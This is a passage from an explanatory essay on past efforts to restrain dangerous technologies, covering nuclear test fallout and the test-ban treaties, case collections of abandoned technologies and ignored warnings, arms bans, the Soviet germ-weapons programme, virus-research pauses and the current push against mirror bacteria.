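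Some of the fallout from the Castle Bravo test fell on Rongelap Atoll, about 110 miles away. Many people there mistook the powder for snow, played in it and ate it (Brookings' *Castle Bravo*). American forces evacuated 236 islanders but did not reach the people of Rongelap and Utirik until two days after the explosion. In April, representatives of the islanders petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests or, failing that, to make them safer and pay for the losses. The United States wrongly replied that there was no medical reason to expect permanent effects on the islanders' general health. The US National Cancer Institute later estimated that fallout might account for as much as 55% of all cancers among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and nearby Ailinginae, and 1.6% among all Marshallese alive between 1948 and 1970, according to the National Security Archive.

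The US government tried to keep the details of the Castle Bravo test secret, but fallout reached the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese tuna boat fishing 14 miles outside the official danger area. The boat returned to port two weeks later with all 23 crew members suffering from radiation exposure. Researchers later estimated their dose at 290 roentgens, while the US Atomic Energy Commission allowed its own staff at most 3.9. One man, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September of a liver illness that the radiation may have worsened. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) reports that his widow received a cheque for about $2,800. In January 1955 the United States paid Japan $2 million for its losses. People injured in the Marshall Islands received no compensation until the mid-1960s.

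Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, responded to Bravo by calling for a "standstill agreement" on tests. On 30 April, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected a moratorium, arguing that the United States was ahead and that the Soviet Union could catch up by breaking a halt at a convenient moment. Meanwhile, the navy made the danger area ten times larger. This addressed the problem of boats getting too close but not the fallout reaching everyone else, just as safer factories had addressed the poisoning of lead workers but not the public's exposure to lead.

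### Strontium in milk and teeth

Nuclear explosions produce strontium-90, a radioactive metal that takes about 29 years to lose half its radioactivity. Rain washes it onto pasture, cows eat the grass, and children drink the milk. Because the body treats strontium-90 like calcium, it becomes part of the children's bones and teeth, where it irradiates the surrounding tissue. According to the Environment & Society Portal's *Strontium 90*, three scientists concluded in "Strontium-90 in Man" in 1957 that it was probably detectable in every human being.

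The next year a group of scientists and citizens in St. Louis, Missouri, began asking parents to send in their children's baby teeth. About 55,000 children eventually gave teeth. Most of the minerals in a baby tooth form around the time of birth, so a tooth roughly shows how much strontium was in the diet in the year the child was born. In 1963 the group announced that children's uptake of strontium had risen thirtyfold since 1951 (Missouri Encyclopedia). Eric Reiss, a physician who worked with the group, presented its results to the Senate in support of the test ban treaty.

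Popular accounts more often give a figure of fifty times, which compares children born in 1950 with children born in 1963. Children born in 1963 kept their first teeth until about 1969, so UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity* can't be right that this finding went to President Kennedy and led to the 1963 treaty. The earlier results still mattered, because they made people see fallout as a contaminant in their own family's milk rather than a problem for foreigners near a test site.

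Strontium in a tooth is evidence of exposure, though, and nobody could identify a particular American child it had made ill. The evidence was therefore at the precursor stage for the general public, but at the injury stage for the islanders and the fishermen. The Atomic Energy Commission denied that atmospheric tests were harming anyone's health, although its own studies had raised questions. An official American study in 2001 tentatively estimated that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

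### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could verify a ban on all tests. The answer was encouraging for explosions in the air, which other countries can detect without sending anyone in because they produce a pressure wave, a radio pulse and radioactive debris that drifts across borders.

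An underground explosion may release none of these. Outsiders can then detect it only from the shaking of the ground, which earthquakes also cause, so seismologists look for differences between the two. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the first movement at every station is away from the source. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so the first movement is away from the source at some stations and towards it at others. The sliding also generates stronger shear waves, which shake the ground from side to side. A shallow earthquake usually sends much larger waves along the surface than an explosion whose first waves are equally strong. Some earthquakes can be identified by depth alone, since nobody can bury a bomb 50 kilometres down.

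These methods work well for large events. For small ones the signal is faint, and background noise can easily hide the direction of the first movement, the main clue scientists relied on in 1958. The Geneva experts still concluded that a network of about 170 control posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to 5 kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. They did not settle who would run the posts or who would decide when inspectors should visit the site of a suspicious tremor.

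Their agreement lasted only a few months. That autumn an American series of underground tests, Hardtack II, seemed to show that explosions were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the experts had thought, and that the Soviet Union had far more small earthquakes to confuse them with. Eisenhower's science adviser told him in 1959 that there might be 1,715 events a year as strong as a half-kiloton explosion. The Soviet delegation called the new data a diversion. The Soviets were right about the number of earthquakes, which US Air Force analysts had badly overestimated. The analysts' work was so secret that other scientists took years to find the mistake.

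The physicist Albert Latter raised a second problem. If a country exploded a bomb in the middle of a huge underground cavity, the air would absorb much of the shock and the surrounding rock would barely shake. In theory this method, called decoupling, could make a 100-kiloton explosion look like a half-kiloton one. A panel of scientists calculated that even a 10-kiloton test would need a hole of about a million cubic metres, and one of Eisenhower's advisers thought the difficulty of digging it "almost insurmountable". But nobody could refute the theory, and opponents of a ban, led by the physicist Edward Teller, used it effectively to argue their case. In 1966 the United States tried the method with a very small bomb in a salt cavity in Mississippi, and the signal was about 70 times weaker than normal.

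### Twenty inspections or three

The Americans and the British wanted the right to send inspectors to a certain number of suspicious sites each year. The Soviet government regarded inspectors as spies. Over three years the gap between the two sides narrowed, but they never closed it:

| Date | American and British position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | About 20 inspections a year | 3 |
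| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | International inspection essential | None |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10, with private authority to accept 5 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | Inspection in principle, then a treaty without it | None |

The figure of 20 had some basis in seismology, since it was about a fifth of the events above a certain strength that instruments would leave unidentified. By 1963 the argument had little to do with seismology. Research had shown that there were fewer confusing earthquakes than the Americans had feared, and nobody could show that five inspections would deter cheating when three would not. Harold Brown, a scientist on the American delegation, had written in 1959 that an inspection had only a very small chance of finding proof of a violation.

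Each side had reasons that went beyond the tests. Eisenhower had wanted inspections partly to get "qualified observers" into a closed country, so the Soviets had some grounds for suspicion. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, admitted in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". In Washington, the Joint Chiefs opposed a full ban and conservative senators demanded a perfect system. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, thought an imperfect ban was less risky than unlimited testing by everyone, but he could not have won over the Senate with that argument. Burr and Montford doubt that agreeing on a number of inspections would have been enough, and they seem to be right, because the dispute over the number reflected both governments' other objections.

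### A pause without a treaty

While the diplomats argued, the three powers stopped testing. The Soviet Union announced a unilateral halt in March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests. On 22 August, the day after the Geneva experts completed their report, Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the others did. The negotiations were to begin on 31 October, and all three countries hurried to test as much as they could before then. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in the first days of November. After that, none of the three is known to have tested until September 1961.

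This moratorium had no inspectors, no text signed by all three countries and, after its first year, no firm term. In December 1959 Eisenhower declared that the United States would be free to resume testing after the end of the month but would voluntarily hold off while the talks continued. The moratorium lasted mainly because of fear of public opinion. American officials repeatedly rejected the Pentagon's requests to resume testing because they expected the rest of the world to blame whoever went first. The talks also helped, since neither side wanted to be blamed for wrecking them. Some American scientists also believed that a halt suited their country. Hans Bethe, who had led a White House study of the question, argued that the United States was ahead and already had weapons of "every type in every yield".

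France did not join the pause, and it tested its first bomb in the Algerian desert in February 1960. The Soviet government complained that an ally of the United States was gaining experience while the Soviet Union refrained from testing.

By the summer of 1961, trust between Washington and Moscow was declining. American officials suspected the Soviets of testing in secret but had no proof, and the head of the CIA told Kennedy that his agency would detect a small test only by luck. Defence officials argued that the country could not safely wait to resume testing, because it did not know what others would do. Kennedy ordered preparations for tests that would begin no earlier than 1962. In early August, with a confrontation building over West Berlin, he told his advisers that the United States should clearly resume testing "fairly soon", and that the difficulty was how it would look at the United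 Nations.

The Soviet Union resumed testing first, which spared Kennedy the difficulty of doing so. Moscow announced its decision on 30 August and exploded the first bomb on 1 September. American intelligence learned of the announcement beforehand, but only in time for the White House to draft a statement (U.S. State Department's *58. Editorial Note*). Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered an immediate ban on atmospheric tests, without inspectors. By 5 September the Soviet Union had carried out three tests, and Kennedy ordered underground tests to begin. "What choice did we have?" he asked afterwards. The first American test, on 15 September, yielded a disappointing 2.6 kilotons.

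The Soviet Union was readier than the United States to resume testing. It immediately began a series of dozens of tests, which must have taken months to prepare while the moratorium was still in place. On 30 October 1961 it exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest in history, although the UN General Assembly had asked it not to. The United States did not resume atmospheric testing until April 1962, when it began a Pacific series called Dominic. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. Those two years account for more than half the explosive power of all atmospheric tests ever conducted, according to figures from the UN's scientific committee on radiation.

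The moratorium stopped almost all new fallout for nearly three years, and some of the tests that followed would have taken place earlier without it, so it would be unfair to say it made matters worse. But it did nothing to reduce either military's wish to test, and it favoured the country that was better at preparing in secret. The US government came to the same conclusion, and when the Joint Chiefs later accepted a treaty, one of their conditions was that the United States stay ready to resume atmospheric tests at short notice. Keeping the ships, aircraft and staff for this cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion before Congress ended the programme in 1993.

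### From Cuba to Moscow

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for almost two weeks the two countries were close to war. The crisis made Kennedy and Khrushchev more interested in an agreement on testing, but they did not reach one right away. In December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy accepting two or three inspections a year, believing an American negotiator had said this would be enough, but the negotiator denied saying so. Talks in January 1963 broke down over the number of inspections, and in March Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he would not add a single one to his offer.

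Kennedy, Macmillan and Khrushchev kept discussing a test ban in private letters, and Norman Cousins, an American editor, helped keep the discussion going through his visits to Khrushchev. On 10 June, in a conciliatory speech at American University, Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others did not. Khrushchev called the speech the best by any president since Roosevelt. On 2 July he proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which would need no inspectors. Negotiators settled the text within about ten days of meeting in Moscow, and the three governments signed the treaty on 5 August. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

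The West had proposed a very similar ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev had rejected it each time, so neither the technology nor the terms can explain why he accepted it in 1963. Fear after the Cuban missile crisis was part of the reason, and so was China. Moscow and Beijing were quarrelling openly, and Averell Harriman, the American negotiator, thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate China for refusing to cooperate on a matter the whole world cared about. Kennedy had China in mind too. He feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and his officials hoped, wrongly, that a ban would put pressure on Beijing and Paris to stop. Both superpowers had also just finished the largest test series in history, so they were giving up less than they would have two years earlier.

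McNamara had told Kennedy in 1962 that a limited ban was attractive because the United States could keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. Underground testing was a substitute, like the replacements for CFCs. It cost more, but it gave the weapons laboratories most of what they wanted and kept most of the fallout out of the air.

### What the treaty stopped

The UN's radiation committee counts 543 tests above ground and 1,876 underground since 1945. Divided roughly at August 1963, the totals are:

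| | Before the treaty | After the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in the atmosphere, under water or in space | About 475 | About 70 |
| Their total yield | About 410 megatons | About 30 megatons |
| Tests underground | Just over 100 | About 1,750 |
| Their total yield | Under 3 megatons | Nearly 90 megatons |

France and China, which did not sign the treaty, carried out all the later atmospheric tests. France refused to sign even when Kennedy hinted that he might share technology that would make French atmospheric tests unnecessary, because President de Gaulle would not accept conditions on French weapons. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964. But France moved its tests underground after 1974, under strong pressure from its Pacific neighbours, and China last tested in the atmosphere in 1980. The treaty probably helped make atmospheric tests disreputable even for countries that had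 rejected it.

Fallout dropped sharply after countries limited testing. By 1967 the amount of strontium-90 falling each year on the northern hemisphere was less than a tenth of what it had been in 1963. Nuclear explosions also create carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, and by 1964 they had almost doubled its concentration in northern air. The excess then fell by roughly half in each of the next two decades, because the oceans and plants were absorbing it and countries had nearly stopped adding more. Carbon-14 decays far too slowly for radioactive decay to explain the decline.

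Atmospheric testing might have stopped without a treaty, since Kennedy had already promised not to be the first to resume it and both sides were learning to test underground. But the Joint Chiefs had asked as recently as April 1963 for an energetic testing programme "in all environments", and the previous voluntary halt had ended in a rush of new tests. The treaty very likely prevented at least one more round of large explosions. Its parties have kept to the ban on atmospheric tests ever since, except when underground tests accidentally leaked radioactive gas across a border.

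The treaty did almost nothing to limit the arms race. The superpowers tested more often after it than before, and the number of nuclear warheads worldwide roughly doubled by the mid-1980s. By removing the fallout, the treaty also removed the main reason ordinary people had objected to testing. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the Senate did not approve the agreement until 1990, after years of argument about whether the Soviets were cheating.

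### The ban that never took effect

The Soviet Union carried out its last test in 1990 and the United States in 1992. On 10 September 1996 the UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions of any size anywhere. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) puts the number of ratifications at 179, which is nearly every country in the world. But the treaty has never entered into force, because 44 named countries with nuclear reactors or research programmes must all ratify it first, and several have not. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, China has signed but not ratified it, India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

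Even so, the ban has worked better than its legal status would suggest. Since 1996, the only countries known to have exploded nuclear devices are India and Pakistan, in 1998, and North Korea, which conducted six tests between 2006 and 2017. The treaty's preparatory organisation runs a worldwide network of seismometers, underwater microphones, low-frequency sound detectors and air samplers, which detected North Korea's first test even though it yielded less than a kiloton. The treaty also provides for on-site inspections, which the two sides could not agree on in 1963, but nobody can demand one until it enters into force. The main nuclear powers can now check ageing warheads without nuclear tests, using computer simulations and experiments too small to start a chain reaction.

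This restraint came under strain in the autumn of 2025, when President Trump directed the "Department of War" to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The order was unclear. As Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads, and it already does so in many ways without nuclear explosions. Some people thought Trump meant missile tests. The energy secretary said the planned tests would not be nuclear explosions, but President Putin asked his own officials for proposals on preparing for tests. Trump also accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny.

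Experts Losey interviewed for *Experts* (2025) agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and use the chance to catch up. The United States has conducted more tests than any other country, so it has the least to learn from new ones. In August 2026 Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned that any resumption would "erode decades of restraint" and might set off an arms race (Lederer, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026).

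The accusations concern explosions small or muffled enough to escape the monitoring network, so they are difficult to prove or disprove. As part of its response, the United States blew up a tunnel with conventional explosives to imitate a decoupled nuclear test, so that its analysts could learn to recognise the kind of signal a hidden Chinese test might produce (Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). Seismologists have become far better at detecting small explosions since Latter described his hole in 1959, but they still can't rule out a very small test in a large enough cavity.

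## Do larger collections of cases show the same pattern?

Larger collections partly show the same pattern. They confirm that people sometimes give up valuable technologies because of a predicted harm, and that governments often fail to act even on a documented one, but they can't show how often either happens. Recombinant DNA, germline editing, the ozone layer and nuclear testing are a poor sample because they became famous for leading to a public appeal or an agreement. Several researchers have tried to gather more cases, but each looked for a particular kind: technologies that people left alone, warnings that governments ignored, or alarms that proved false.

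### Technologies that people left alone

The longest list is by Matthijs Maas, who put it at about 160 candidate cases and gave each a subjective rating for the strength of the restraint. Many of the cases still needed much more analysis. The list covers restraint that one country or company chose alone, that several agreed on, or that outsiders imposed. It also includes technologies that people developed and then abandoned, and cases of delay.

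The examples in Maas's Verfassungsblog essay vary widely. Edward Teller, the physicist who fought the test ban, planned a 10-gigaton bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States abandoned Project West Ford, a scheme to secure its radio communications with half a billion copper needles in orbit. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Maas concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect, but better than one would predict from self-interest and often better than people expected at the time. Countries and companies seem to have held back on their own more easily when a technology needed long development with no profitable product along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it.

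Some of the 160 examples are doubtful, so the figure is best read as a count of possible cases that still need checking. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine and better for touring, but electric cars also had short range and soon cost much more than a Ford. The essay also includes a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, but historians have shown that Japanese farmers kept large numbers of guns throughout the period, mostly to protect crops from animals.

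### Temptations that people resisted

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely effects of AI, set a stricter test. To qualify for AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, a case must involve someone who could have expected substantial value from a technology but passed it up because of harms that would fall on other people. This excludes inventions that simply failed. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher there, investigated three cases, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of what people gave up:

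| Technology | Estimated value given up | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering to cool the planet | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Accidents, and local opposition that grew into national movements |
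| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives during COVID-19 | Ethics boards risk blame for harm and get little credit for benefits |

When AI Impacts last revised the list in October 2023, it still classed eleven more entries, including CFCs and the genetic engineering of humans, only as "plausible cases".

The main finding of AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* is that social norms can hold back very valuable technologies, especially when enforceable rules support them. For example, a drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of regulators would probably have lost doctors' cooperation as well as its licence application. Scientists seem to have the most influence while a technology is young. Climate researchers long treated geoengineering as taboo, but the taboo depended on so few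 people that it gave way quickly. Within two years of a prominent breach in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold.

Heninger's cases also suggest that limits on use slow development. Nuclear reactors, as is usual for new technologies, at first became cheaper as companies built more of them. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition raised costs and reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely.

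AI Impacts acknowledges weaknesses in this work and warns that the writing sounds more confident than its author is. The biggest doubt is about who would have received the money. Vaccines that arrived a month earlier would have been enormously valuable to the world, but Pfizer could have collected only a little of that value, so its incentive may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. This doubt is serious because the project's own rule requires someone who expected to capture the value. Geoengineering is the weakest of the three cases on this point, since a cooler planet benefits everyone and nobody can charge for it.

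### Warnings that governments ignored

The European Environment Agency, an EU body, looked for failures when it compiled the first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), which contains 14 histories of hazards such as asbestos, benzene, CFCs and mad cow disease. The agency asked each author when the first credible scientific warning came, what regulators and others did about it, and what losses resulted from their action or inaction.

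Asbestos had one of the longest delays. In 1898 a British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reported that breathing the sharp particles in asbestos dust had injured people. Britain decided to ban white asbestos a hundred years later, when asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year there. Researchers expected past exposure to cause another 250,000 to 400,000 cancers in western Europe over the following 35 years. The evidence of harm to workers had reached the injury stage before the industry grew large, but governments still let it grow.

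A second volume, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added leaded petrol, tobacco smoke, the mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan and other cases. Its editors concluded that in all nine of its histories of health hazards, there had been more than enough evidence for much earlier action, companies had been slow and sometimes obstructive, and independent research had proved valuable.

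The agency chose most of these cases because someone had given a warning and governments had not acted. The volumes are therefore good evidence of how delays happen, but not of how often warnings are right. A historian who starts with asbestos deaths and works backwards will always find an early warning that was correct. Many contributors had also taken part in the events they described. Joseph Farman, who discovered the ozone hole, wrote the chapter on the chemicals that caused it. The agency was open about this, and it invited industry representatives to submit false alarms for the first volume, but none of their suggestions held up.

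### Alarms that proved false

The 2013 volume tried to fill this gap. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 cases that other writers, most of them critics of regulation, had presented as false alarms. To count as genuine, a case had to meet two conditions. Regulators must have acted against a suspected risk, and later evidence must have given at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the activity did not pose it. The 88 cases fell into six groups:

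| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

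Only two of the four genuine false alarms were limits on a technology. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin because it gave rats bladder cancer, but scientists later found that the mechanism probably doesn't matter in people. American regulators also held back food irradiation for years after animal studies raised doubts about it. In the other two cases, the government promoted an activity to guard against a disaster that never came. It urged farmers to plant extra corn in 1971 and set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic in 1976. Precaution sometimes does harm of its own, and officials suspended the vaccination campaign over a rare nerve disorder after it had reached 40 million people.

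Hansen and Tickner's evidence does not support their conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with ignored warnings. The agency's editors had deliberately collected ignored warnings, so the ratio between the two groups is very weak evidence of how common false alarms are.

The figure of four is also uncertain. It comes from an earlier analysis by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox replied in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) that they had called risks "real" without demonstrating harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts and statistical associations as proven causes. Some of their verdicts do look generous to the regulators, such as listing the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk,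 which few food scientists would accept.

The share of false alarms depends more on how the unsettled cases turn out than on any single verdict. Of the 32 cases that the review classed as either real risks or false alarms, four, or one in eight, were false alarms. If all 32 unsettled cases also turned out to be harmless, the figure would be 36 in 64, or more than half. That is an upper limit, because regulators never acted on some of the unsettled cases, but the range is still very wide.

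The definition also leaves out harmful mistakes made by anyone other than regulators. Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, is classed among the cases where regulators never acted. Its manufacturer withdrew it in 1983 because of lawsuits claiming that it caused birth defects. Later evidence showed that it did not, but American women had no equivalent until 2013. The 88 cases also omit the recombinant DNA rules, although the rules for ordinary cloning in *E. coli* K-12 would probably have met the definition.

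### Balloons and blinding lasers

All these collections are weak on why some early limits last and others don't. Two arms bans make a useful comparison because governments adopted both before the weapons had done much damage.

At The Hague in 1899, governments agreed not to drop projectiles or explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of similar nature". Austria had floated small bombs over Venice in 1849 with little effect, so the harm was still mostly conjecture. The ban lasted five years, a limit requested by an American delegate, William Crozier. He argued that balloons were then too inaccurate to be useful but that a better aircraft might one day shorten wars. The ban lapsed as airships and aeroplanes were improving. When a second conference renewed it in 1907, France, Germany, Russia, Japan and Italy did not sign. An Italian pilot dropped grenades on Ottoman positions in Libya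 in 1911, and German airships were bombing Belgian cities within weeks of war breaking out in 1914.

The ban on blinding lasers has done much better. In October 1995 governments agreed to prohibit the use and transfer of laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. The weapons were nearly ready. China had just shown a portable one at arms fairs, and the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted one, which the Pentagon cancelled that October. More than 100 countries have since joined the ban, and nobody has confirmed the use of such a weapon in war.

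Both bans came early, so early action can't explain why one held and the other failed. The difference was that armies wanted aircraft much more than blinding lasers. Aircraft became more useful every year after 1899, while a blinding laser gave soldiers little that a rifle didn't, and every army had to worry about its own pilots' eyes. The 1995 ban also restricted armies very little. They can still use lasers to measure distances, aim weapons and temporarily dazzle people, and they don't break the rules if a legitimate use happens to blind someone.

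### A treaty broken in secret

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was much stricter, prohibiting countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons. Japanese forces had spread plague in China during the Second World War, so some harm had already occurred, but nobody had suffered the kind of epidemic that governments feared most. President Nixon had given up the American programme in 1969, partly because the United States already had nuclear weapons and did not need germ weapons.

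The Soviet Union was one of the three countries responsible for looking after the treaty, but soon after signing it, it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that hid a large part of a weapons programme employing tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people downwind. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. Foreign governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

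AI Impacts names the Soviet programme as its best example of a government secretly doing something widely regarded as unethical. The secrecy was possible because the convention had no inspectors and a weapons plant looks much like a vaccine factory. Nuclear tests in the air, however, could be detected, and monitoring stations eventually traced the illegal CFCs. The lack of verification also made honest compliance hard to believe. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote that he and his colleagues never accepted that the Americans had really stopped.

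The treaty has had some value. Nearly every country has joined it, and no government now openly admits to having biological weapons. But in 1985 a historian counting cases of restraint would probably have mistakenly included the Soviet Union.

### The dispute over virus experiments

Even a large disaster may not settle an argument about restraining a technology. COVID-19 killed millions of people and intensified the argument over virus research, but did not resolve it.

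The argument began in 2011, when laboratories in the Netherlands and Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers voluntarily paused such work for about a year. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments that it reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. The decision followed accidents in federal laboratories that summer, including the possible exposure of dozens of workers to live anthrax. The accidents did not involve the altered viruses, so they were at most a precursor of the feared harm.

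The halt covered 21 projects, but officials soon let ten of them continue. In December 2017 the government lifted the halt and introduced a review of risky proposals, which examined only a handful. The halt applied only to federally funded research, so it did not bind private laboratories or foreign governments. In 2016 US officials also decided that it did not cover a grant for work on bat coronaviruses, part of which took place at the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

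After the pandemic began in Wuhan, that decision became the subject of a bitter dispute. US health officials said the viruses in the funded experiments were too distantly related to the virus that causes COVID-19 to have become it. Critics replied that nobody outside China had seen the institute's full records. In June 2025 an expert group convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) concluded that most of the available evidence pointed to a natural origin in animals, but the group could not rule out a laboratory accident without more information from China.

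American policy changed even though the question was still open. A stricter review system, announced in 2024, was due to start in May 2025. That month President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days, a deadline they missed. He also ordered them to end federal funding for dangerous experiments in China and some other countries, and to suspend such work elsewhere until the new rules were ready.

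COVID-19 did much more harm than the ozone hole but led to less agreement, perhaps because its origin is less certain. Scientists proved what caused the hole within three years of reporting it, but nobody has evidence that good about where COVID-19 came from. People who think it came from a market see little reason in the pandemic to restrict laboratories, while those who suspect a leak think the restrictions came far too late.

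### Mirror bacteria

The clearest current attempt at early restraint concerns mirror bacteria, a hypothetical kind of organism. Many of life's molecules could come in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands, but living things generally use only one. Proteins consist of "left-handed" amino acids, for instance, and DNA contains "right-handed" sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms.

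Immune systems, digestive enzymes and the viruses that kill bacteria all work by fitting particular molecular shapes, and a mirror bacterium would have the wrong shapes. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) explains that it might therefore infect people, animals and plants without setting off their normal defences. It would also have trouble finding food, since many nutrients would be the wrong way round for it. But some nutrients are identical to their mirror images, and The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* points out that scientists could engineer the bacteria to digest others.

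In December 2024 an international group that included two Nobel laureates published a warning about mirror life in *Science* and a 299-page technical report. They wrote that they could not rule out "pervasive lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species", including humans (quoted in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*). The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025) compares the halt they called for to the recombinant DNA moratorium. The resemblance is close, because some of the signatories had been working towards mirror life and gave it up. They believe nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria.

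The call has gained support quickly. In February 2026 the WHO explained why mirror life could plausibly be catastrophic, and ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026) summarises its advice as continuing work on useful mirror molecules but drawing clear red lines around organisms that can reproduce. A UNESCO committee has recommended a global moratorium, and two funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, have said they won't fund attempts to create mirror organisms, according to ECOticias. Some of this activity comes from the group that issued the original warning. The National Academies held their workshop at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which the group also uses to organise meetings.

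There is still no binding international rule. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes starting with a code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders, which might prepare the way for government action. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues that secrecy would be impossible and destabilising, and that the United States should work with China from the start. This is sensible advice given the Soviet case, since scientists who work openly with each other are more likely to notice a hidden project.

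*A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that mirror life could become possible in 10 to 30 years, so scientists may have plenty of time. But the UN's scientific advisory board found in March 2026 that the ability to make it is growing (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). Many of the steps towards a mirror cell are also steps towards useful drugs, because the body's enzymes break down mirror molecules slowly. Almost everyone agrees that scientists shouldn't make a mirror bacterium, but they disagree about which of the earlier steps to stop.

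Mirror life is not yet strong evidence about restraint. People gave up a goal that was still years out of reach. They lost little by doing so, and chemists can make many useful mirror molecules without a living cell. Restraint will be properly tested when a laboratory is able to build a mirror cell and has a reason to.

### How the samples mislead

Maas warns that every list of abandoned technologies is probably too short, but lists of known violations probably also leave out many cases. If Pasechnik had not defected from the Soviet Union, the Biological Weapons Convention might have looked like a success for years longer. Nobody knows whether more cases of restraint or more violations are missing, so we can't safely assume that the full record of restraint is better than the known one.

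It can be hard to tell whether a technology was restrained or was merely costly or useless, as nuclear power shows. AI Impacts treats nuclear power as a temptation that countries resisted and says that safety oversight raised American construction costs tenfold. Hansen and Tickner blame economics. By September 1974, more than four years before the accident at Three Mile Island, American utilities had already delayed 57 of 191 planned plants by a year or more. Fourteen months later they had deferred 122. Inflation, expensive loans and slower growth in demand for electricity all played a part. Both explanations can be partly right, because a safety rule can stop a reactor, as a ban would, by making it too expensive to build.

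Whether anyone kept trying to go ahead can help distinguish restraint from lack of interest. CFC producers fought restrictions for over a decade, and embryo-editing companies are now looking for ways around the American rules, so in both cases the limits have held back people who wanted to proceed. Nuclear-powered aircraft, another of Maas's examples, would be a weak example of restraint by this test, because cost was one of the reasons for dropping them and missiles soon did the same job.

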